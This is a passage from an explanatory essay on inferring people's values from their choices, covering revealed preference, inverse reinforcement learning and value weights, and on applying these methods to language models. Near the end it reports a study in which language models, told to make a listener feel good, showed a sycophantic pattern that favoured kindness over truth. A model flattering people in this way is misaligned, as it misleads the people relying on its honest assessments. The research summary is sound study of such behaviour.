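Reddit users also liked jokes, while the raters in PRISM and HH-RLHF disliked them. A developer who combines these datasets trains one system on preferences that partly cancel out, as in the canteen's pooled 5. The developer may not want to average preferences about refusals at all. Movva and colleagues changed the labels on harmful examples in LMArena where people had voted against a refusal. Systems trained on the relabelled data scored 37 percent better on a safety test, with no loss in general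 performance.

However, the table alone doesn't show that these populations have opposite tastes. Visitors to LMArena vote against refusals of all sorts of requests, while the HH-RLHF result concerns violent and illegal ones, so the same person could easily agree with both. A joke may also suit a Reddit thread better than a conversation about abortion with an assistant.

The preferences a dataset reveals also depend on the answers people choose between. People contributing to PRISM and to another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and they differed in content, such as whether they recommended environmentally friendly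 options. PRISM raters might care just as much about the environment, but their choices can't show it if both answers in every pair treat it the same way. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the preferences people express in it.

### A fair test of transfer

A test of whether a profile carries over to other people should change only the people. If the menus also change, the profile can change even when both groups have the same weights. Both groups should therefore choose from the same options, or at least from options with the same spread of features.

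The features also have to mean the same thing to both groups, and in both tasks if the task changes. Oliveira and colleagues assumed that having money in the new game was like having onions in the pot, but onions are valuable only once they are in a soup. Asking players how they see each situation would be a useful check before transferring the weights.

The way people record their choices can also create a difference between groups. The LAPIS raters scored art from 0 to 100 and the students from 0 to 6, which is one reason Higashi can't attribute the difference in spread to culture. A vote on a public forum, a paid annotator's choice and a rating on a scale may give different answers even when they come from the same person. If we have to use two methods, some people in each group should use both.

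Researchers could run a similar test on Oliveira and colleagues' agents. New White and Latino participants would play the money game with the same balances, expenses and screens, and the researchers would fix the agents' predictions in advance. They would then compare each group agent's predictions for new members of its group with those of an agent trained on everyone. If the group agents predicted no better, dividing people by group would have added nothing in that task. The researchers would also train a third agent on a few of each player's own choices to measure how much the group average had missed.

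## From a profile of choices to the values behind them

Three customers of a canteen each order the vegetable curry on 80 of 100 days and the lamb curry on the other 20. They have the same profile, and a logit fit gives each of them a weight of 1.39 on vegetable dishes. But one customer wants to spare animals, another wants to eat healthily, and the third began ordering the vegetable curry years ago and now takes it from the same spot on the counter without thinking. Here is what we would expect when something changes:

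| Change | Wants to spare animals | Wants to eat healthily | Acts from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamb now comes from cells grown in a laboratory | Orders more lamb | No change | No change |
| The cook mentions that the vegetable curry is much saltier | No change | Orders more lamb | No change |
| The two dishes swap places on the counter | No change | No change | Takes more lamb |

The profile summarises all three customers' orders equally well. To explain the orders, it would also have to predict how each customer responds to new information, new reasons and time to reflect. Adding features for harm to animals, salt and position on the counter wouldn't let an observer tell from the orders which one should get the weight, because the vegetable curry differed from the lamb in the same three ways on all 100 days.

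### What a choice reveals

Many economists have tried to do without the reasons behind people's choices. In the revealed-preference approach, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, a person's preferences are whatever their choices show them to be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces inverse reinforcement learning back to this tradition. The revealed-preference approach gets its mathematical support from representation theorems, which prove that if someone's ranking of options obeys certain rules of consistency, some utility function reproduces the ranking. The theorems don't show that the person uses that function to decide.

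The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that a choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose two people leave their umbrellas at home, and each would lose 1 point to the inconvenience of carrying one. The first would lose 5 points by getting wet but thinks the chance of rain is 10 percent. The second would lose 1 point by getting wet and thinks the chance is 50 percent. Both expect to lose 0.5 points by leaving the umbrella, so they behave identically. Then both hear a forecast that puts the chance at 90 percent. The first now expects to lose 4.5 points and takes the umbrella, while the second expects to lose 0.9 and still leaves it. We could not have predicted this from their earlier choices without knowing what they believed.

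The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a guest who politely leaves the last apple in a fruit bowl but would take an apple if there were two. To an observer who records only whether the guest takes an apple, the guest seems to prefer nothing to an apple when there is one in the bowl, and an apple to nothing when there are two. If we add a feature for taking the last apple, the guest's choices become consistent. But we would think of adding it only because we already know about manners.

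Sen also pointed out that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right even when it makes them worse off. Suppose a nurse works every Christmas so that colleagues with children can stay home. A logit fit gives her a positive weight on working at Christmas, which correctly predicts that she will volunteer again. A scheduling program that treated the weight as a liking for Christmas shifts would assign her one even in a year when nobody else wanted the day off.

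Part of the trouble is that "preference" has several meanings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, and a judgement that it is better all things considered. The nurse is disposed to work at Christmas and judges it better to do so, but she may not like it.

Habit also weakens the link between choice and judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people don't weigh their values before every action, because they can store the result of earlier deliberation and reuse it. They think we can still understand a habit through the person's values. For the third canteen customer, that would mean finding out why they first chose the vegetable curry and whether the reason still holds. We can't learn either of these things from the 100 orders.

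A defender of profiles can accept all of this and reply that the method is meant only to provide a predictive summary. Abbeel and Ng, for example, set out to reproduce driving and gave up the guarantee of finding the driver's true reward. The canteen's manager needs to know how much vegetable curry to cook, and for that purpose the three customers are the same. This is a good defence as long as conditions don't change. But when the cook mentions the salt, the summary fails even at prediction, because it predicts the same choices for three people who are about to behave differently. The defence also doesn't cover the scheduling program, which used a prediction of what the nurse would do as a guide to what would be good for her.

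As with the cyclist, we could ask the customers for their reasons, but we would have to check the answers. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) describes an experiment in which people picked their favourite jam in a taste test. The experimenters secretly switched the jams and asked for an explanation, and participants justified a choice they had not made. If a customer says they choose for the animals' sake, we can check whether they order the laboratory lamb when it becomes available.

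### Are weights on the right features enough?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong starting point for describing what people value. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. They contrast preferences with what philosophers call thick concepts, such as health, honesty and humour, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. When we know that somebody values honesty, we can work out what they would think of a situation they have never faced.

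They also argue that a single reward number leaves out some of what people care about. If the reward is a sum over separate steps, it can't represent the wish to keep a promise unless the description of each step includes the promises made so far. Carla had the same problem when she wanted her dishes to average 5 over the week. A single number also makes one option better than the other or the two equal, whereas people sometimes find that neither is better and they aren't equal either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

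We can make a narrower claim than the one Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attack. Perhaps the reward can be a weighted sum as long as the features are themselves values, such as helpfulness or fairness, so that each weight measures how much a value counts. They like much about this proposal but have two objections.

One objection is that many values aren't observable features. To judge whether a research paper is novel, we have to compare it with everything already published. To judge whether an action is helpful, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do. But $\phi$ doesn't have to be simple in the formula $r = w\cdot\phi$. If a program could judge helpfulness reliably, its score could be one of the features. The difficulty is that most of what we want to know about a value would then be in $\phi$, while inverse reinforcement learning estimates the weights $w$.

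The other objection is that a weighted sum assumes people can always trade one value against another. We can partly test this with a long survey in which someone chooses between pairs of jobs. Suppose that when two jobs in the same country differ only by £5,000 in pay, she takes the better-paid one 88 percent of the time, so the extra pay adds 2 points to a job's value in the logit model. When one job is in the poor democracy and the other is in the rich autocracy, she picks each half the time. If she values these two jobs equally, adding £5,000 to the pay of one should raise its share from 50 to 88 percent. If its share stays near 50 percent, one fixed set of weights can't fit both results.

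Such a result could mean that she finds the two countries incomparable, but she might instead make more mistakes when options differ in many ways, which would also weaken the effect of the money. If she is making mistakes, she would benefit from a helper that worked out which country she really prefers, but if she has no such preference, the helper can't find one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people, so we shouldn't assume that someone whose choices split 50/50 values the options equally.

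Some people refuse certain trades. A witness who would never lie for money gives honesty absolute priority, which no finite weight can express exactly. But if the largest bribe on record is worth 10 points, a weight of 100 on honesty reproduces all the witness's recorded choices. The model goes wrong only when somebody offers a bribe worth more than 100 points. It then predicts a lie with great confidence, an error we could not have foreseen from the record.

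Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing the single sum with a three-stage model. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then compares the values as far as they can, and then acts on the resulting ranking, which may have gaps. The middle stage can depend on context and can produce reasons for a trade-off as well as the trade-off itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that an observer give more weight to choices people deliberated over for longer. This would help with the canteen's third customer, whose unthinking orders currently count as much as anyone's.

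They present this as a research programme and report no experiment showing that it predicts choices better than a weighted sum. They also accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other. This narrower claim is convincing for choosing a route to work, which is probably such a task, but much less so for decisions like emigration.

### First what a value means, then how much it counts

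*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) builds a method around weights on values. Suppose two drivers who both care about sustainability take different roads. They may disagree about what sustainability means, with one trying to save fuel and the other avoiding roads through parks. Or they may agree on the meaning, but one cares more about getting home quickly. A single set of weights on fuel, parks and time would mix these two kinds of disagreement.

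The method therefore separates them. It starts from a list of named values that people have already judged relevant to the task. For each value $i$, it learns a grounding, which is a function $R_i(s,a)$ that scores how well an action in a given state serves that value. Then it learns the agent's value system, a set of weights for combining the scores:

$$r(s,a) = w_1R_1(s,a) + w_2R_2(s,a) + \dots + w_nR_n(s,a)$$

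Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapt existing algorithms to learn from demonstrations and from comparisons, which specify the better of two trajectories. Each learned reward has a name, so a person can look at the grounding for "sustainability" and object that it ignores parks. Nobody could make that objection to the unnamed features of a behaviour foundation model.

They tested the method on two simulated tasks, firefighting and choosing routes on a road network based on Shanghai's. The meanings of the values were especially hard to learn in the firefighting task. The weights were harder to learn in the route task, because a route that served one value often served another.

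As with the cyclist's trees and traffic, weights on correlated values can be wrong and still predict behaviour well. The error matters more when each weight is named after a value. Suppose a driver cares only about speed and sustainability, but a program also gives comfort some weight because the fast roads are usually comfortable. Anyone reading the learned weights would conclude that the driver would give up some speed for enough comfort, which the driver would never do.

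The method also assumes that values guide the agent's behaviour and that only outcomes matter. Both assumptions were certain to hold for the simulated agents. A person who keeps a promise out of duty fits the method only if we count "promise kept" as an outcome. Because the method combines values in a weighted sum, it also assumes that they can always be traded off against each other. Its main advance is that data can correct the meaning it gives each value.

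### Preferences that choosing creates

People also come to like what they have chosen, but we have so far assumed that the agent's values exist before the observer tries to find them. In the classic experiment on this effect, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The second time, they rate the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower.

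This result has another explanation. Ratings are noisy, so a person who gave two snacks a 6 may have liked one slightly more all along. They would then tend to choose that snack and rate it higher the second time, with no change in taste. Hornsby and Love describe a later experiment that avoids this problem. Participants pressed one of two keys to choose between holiday destinations they couldn't see, and the experimenters then told them which destination they had picked. The experimenters had assigned the choices at random, so these could not reflect anyone's taste. Participants' later ratings still shifted in favour of the destination they thought they had chosen.

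Hornsby and Love's own model is a version of the ideal-point model in which the ideal moves. The agent has a target $t$ and an attention weight $w_j$ for each feature, and it values an option $x$ at

$$a(x) = -\gamma\sqrt{\sum_j w_j\left(\phi_j(x)-t_j\right)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly distance matters. These values determine the probability of each choice by the logit rule. After each choice, the agent adjusts its target and its attention slightly, in whichever direction makes the choice it has just made more probable. An observer who fits a logit model does the same calculation to learn about somebody else. In this model, the agent uses it on itself.

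In the simulation, options of type A had features near (0.2, 0.8) and options of type B had features near (0.2, 0.2), like two beers that taste the same but have different labels. The agent started with a target of (0.5, 0.5), equally far from both. Suppose its first choice is a typical A. Both types are equally far from the target on the first feature, so changing the target there wouldn't make A more probable, and the target moves only on the second feature. The next choice is then slightly more likely to be an A, which moves the target further. After 10,000 choices, the agent strongly preferred type A and paid most attention to the second feature, which distinguished A from B.

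An observer who averaged the later choices would put the target near (0.2, 0.8) and would predict the agent well. But the agent did not start with that preference, and with different luck in its first few choices it would have ended up preferring type B. Earlier, availability distorted the profile without changing the agent's taste, but here the options an agent meets first can change its taste.

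Two large online experiments tested whether people behave like this. In one, about 1,000 participants designed a toy robot, then met another robot made from all the options they had rejected. Both robots turned around, showing random patterns on their backs. Participants most liked the pattern found only on their own robot, followed by the pattern both robots shared, and least liked the pattern found only on the other robot. The difference between the first two was small, with an effect size of 0.09, compared with 0.39 between the first and last.

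But participants may also have liked their own robot's pattern out of loyalty. The rejected robot frowned, participants read that it disliked their design, and they had to click on their own robot to reassure it. A group who received a robot instead of designing one would have helped to separate loyalty from the effect of choosing.

In the other experiment, 953 Americans voted for one of two invented candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. Participants then learned that the candidates held opposite views on abortion, immigration or trade, which the experimenters had assigned at random. Participants marked their own view on a scale from 1 (left-wing) to 100 (right-wing).

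| Participants | Median when their candidate was left-wing | Median when their candidate was right-wing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 56 |
| Closer to the Democrats | 31.5 | 40 |
| Closer to the Republicans | 49.5 | 82 |

The difference for Democrats narrowly missed statistical significance. The medians also make the overall effect look larger than it is. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one whose candidate was right-wing would give the more right-wing answer about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

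The experimenters assigned the candidates' views at random, so we can be fairly sure that those views influenced participants' answers. It is less clear that they changed anyone's values. Participants answered immediately, on a scale that showed which candidate they had chosen, and nobody asked them again a week later. Some may have been backing their candidate without changing their minds about abortion.

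People may also lack a preference because they don't know enough to have one. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread), which affects what ground is safe to walk on. If this buyer chooses deep and shallow lugs equally often, a logit fit gives lug depth a weight of zero. An experienced walker who keeps to easy paths might also get a weight of zero. A short explanation of lug depth could change the buyer's next choice, but probably not the experienced walker's.

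Saracay and colleagues sort features by what a person needs in order to form a preference about them. For some features a question is enough, for others the person has to see examples, and for the rest they need a technical explanation. In a study of 25 people shopping for a sweater, nobody could state a preference on all ten features when first asked. People went on to state a preference 85 percent of the time when they asked for examples and 75 percent of the time when they asked for an explanation. However, the study counted any written answer as a preference and didn't check whether people stuck to it.

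They then built simulated shoppers on these principles and had five language models advise them. When one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given the shopper's full preferences, it found the right item 94.3 percent of the time. When it had to learn them through five turns of conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6 percent of the time. No model got above 56 percent on any kind of product, and none volunteered explanations of technical features. The shoppers failed partly because they sometimes saw the right item but didn't know enough to recognise it.

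Each simulated shopper has a fixed ideal item from the start, and the conversation only reveals more of it, although the study's title refers to constructing preferences. The fixed ideal makes the benchmark easy to score, but it also means that an adviser can't change what a shopper wants, whereas choices do change preferences in Hornsby and Love's model. An observer of real shoppers would have to allow for their preferences changing as well as being revealed.

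### When the agent is a language model

A language model's developers know what reward they trained it with, so researchers can check an inferred reward against it. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with two small models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained each model to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Then they tried to recover that reward from the model's outputs with a version of Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin method. The features were the model's own internal representations of a text, and the expert's feature expectation was the average of these representations over the texts the model produced.

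The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger. The researchers also used them to train new copies of the models. The table shows how often each version produced toxic text in response to a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Before training | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the recovered reward |
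|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The recovered reward had the same effect on the smaller model as the original reward did. The larger model is a weak test, because even the original reward barely changed its behaviour.

The method learned from pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts, so the researchers had already specified which difference to look for. An auditor who doesn't know what a developer trained for would have no such pairs. The features also have no names, so a reader can't tell from the weights what the model avoids.

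The procedure also produced 60 different rewards, one after each round of fitting. Eight of them classified texts about equally well, but some mainly punished toxic text and others mainly rewarded clean text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because the rewards might reflect different human preferences. But all eight came from one model and one set of data, so their differences show that the same evidence fits several rewards. These rewards need not match the preferences of any group of people. Even a reward that perfectly matched the one used in training would tell us what the developers rewarded, which can differ from what the trained agent pursues, as happened with Brown and Young's maze agents.

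Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, start with named values instead. They borrow a model of how people stay polite when the truth is unwelcome. A speaker has tasted a friend's cake and chooses a remark $u$ to maximise

$$\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

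up to some noise. The three terms measure how well the remark conveys the speaker's real opinion, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it shows the listener the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project.

To see how the first two terms trade off, suppose the cake deserves one star out of five. After hearing "terrible", the listener gives one star a probability of 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars on average. After "not amazing", the probability is 0.3 and the average is 2.2. The informational term is the logarithm of the probability, so "terrible" scores ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98 higher on information, while "not amazing" scores 1.0 higher on kindness. If we ignore the third term, the choice between the two remarks shows which weight is larger.

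Murthy and colleagues gave a series of such situations, with eight possible remarks, to now-superseded language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Versions that reasoned before answering projected more honesty than those that didn't. Instructing the models to be informative or to make the listener feel good moved the fitted weights in the expected directions, and much further than the same goals moved people's weights.

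The researchers had also predicted that a sycophantic speaker in this model would strongly project kindness but give little weight to either the truth or the listener's feelings. They found that pattern when they told models to make someone feel good. The evidence would be stronger if the pattern also appeared in models trained to flatter, which the researchers suggest testing next.

The response to instructions shows that the weights measure something real about the models' answers, and that a fitted weight describes a model together with its instructions. The evidence for the fit is modest. On new data, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random. Murthy and colleagues add that they took the three values from studies of people, and that a different set might describe language models better.

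In a separate experiment, the researchers followed two open models through training. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and differences between the two original models persisted whichever feedback they received. So a developer who attributes a model's weights to the feedback may be looking mainly at what the model learned before receiving it.

### Fair shares and changed descriptions

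Other researchers have had language models play games with money. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum and the other has to accept. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, found that most models prefer equal splits in games of the dictator type. They describe this with a standard formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which a player who receives $x$ while the other receives $y$ has a utility of

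$$x - \alpha\max(y-x,\,0) - \beta\max(x-y,\,0)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much the player minds having less than the other player, and $\beta$ how much the player minds having more. Cook and colleagues estimate that language models dislike inequality more than people in similar experiments do.

An agent that dislikes inequality may mind having more than others ($\beta$) much more than it minds having less ($\alpha$). *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a $\beta$ of about 0.54 for Google's Gemma, which also accepts any positive offer in the ultimatum game. Accepting 1 unit out of 10 implies an $\alpha$ of no more than 1/8. In people, $\alpha$ is usually larger than $\beta$. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar behavior in several models, which gave away more than people did in the dictator game and, in most cases,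 would accept less in the ultimatum game. Giving generously and accepting bad deals could reflect a concern for fairness or just agreeableness.

We can use the formula to test whether a player who splits evenly cares about inequality at all. Suppose the player has 10 units and whatever it gives away is multiplied before it reaches the other player. With a $\beta$ of 0.54, the formula makes different predictions from a simple rule of giving half:

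| Multiplier | Gift if $\beta = 0.54$ | Gift under the rule "give half" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 5 |

With a multiplier of 4, a gift of 2 leaves both players with 8. With a multiplier of 0.25, each unit given away narrows the gap by 1.25 units. That is worth only 0.68 to the player, less than the unit given up, so giving leaves the player worse off. Unlike the ordinary dictator game, these two games can distinguish the formula from the rule.

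Cook and colleagues also found that the preferences were easy to change. When they masked the social context of a game, the models moved towards keeping as much as possible. Whether this is evidence against stable values depends on what the masking removed. If the new wording hid the fact that another person would get the money, the models responded to a relevant reason, since a person who cares about fairness to others has no reason to share with an account that may belong to nobody. It would be stronger evidence against a value if behaviour changed when the wording changed but all the relevant facts stayed the same. Ma reports something close to this in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, where the models' choices in dictator games varied with the wording of the prompt and followed no clear pattern.

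An earlier version of the study by Cook and colleagues (listed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City as Cook, 2025) used a more complicated task, about when to accept a job offer, to estimate the rate at which models discount the future. It also found that some of the models' answers might not fit any consistent set of preferences. An estimation program returns a discount rate even when the choices are inconsistent, so researchers should check for consistency before interpreting the rate.

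With a language model, researchers can also change the internal activity that produces a choice, which they can rarely do with a person. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a direction in a model's internal activity from the dictator game. Pushing the activity along this direction made the model give away more, and pushing it the other way made it give less. Pushing along the same direction changed the model's contributions to a shared fund, its investments that relied on another player's trustworthiness, and its behaviour in both roles of the ultimatum game.

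This is better evidence of a common cause than similar profiles would be, because the researchers intervened on the model and the effect carried over to games they had not used to find the direction. The cause could still be concern for the other player or a general tendency to name generous amounts. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the other player is already rich, or will burn the money, and seeing whether it still gives.
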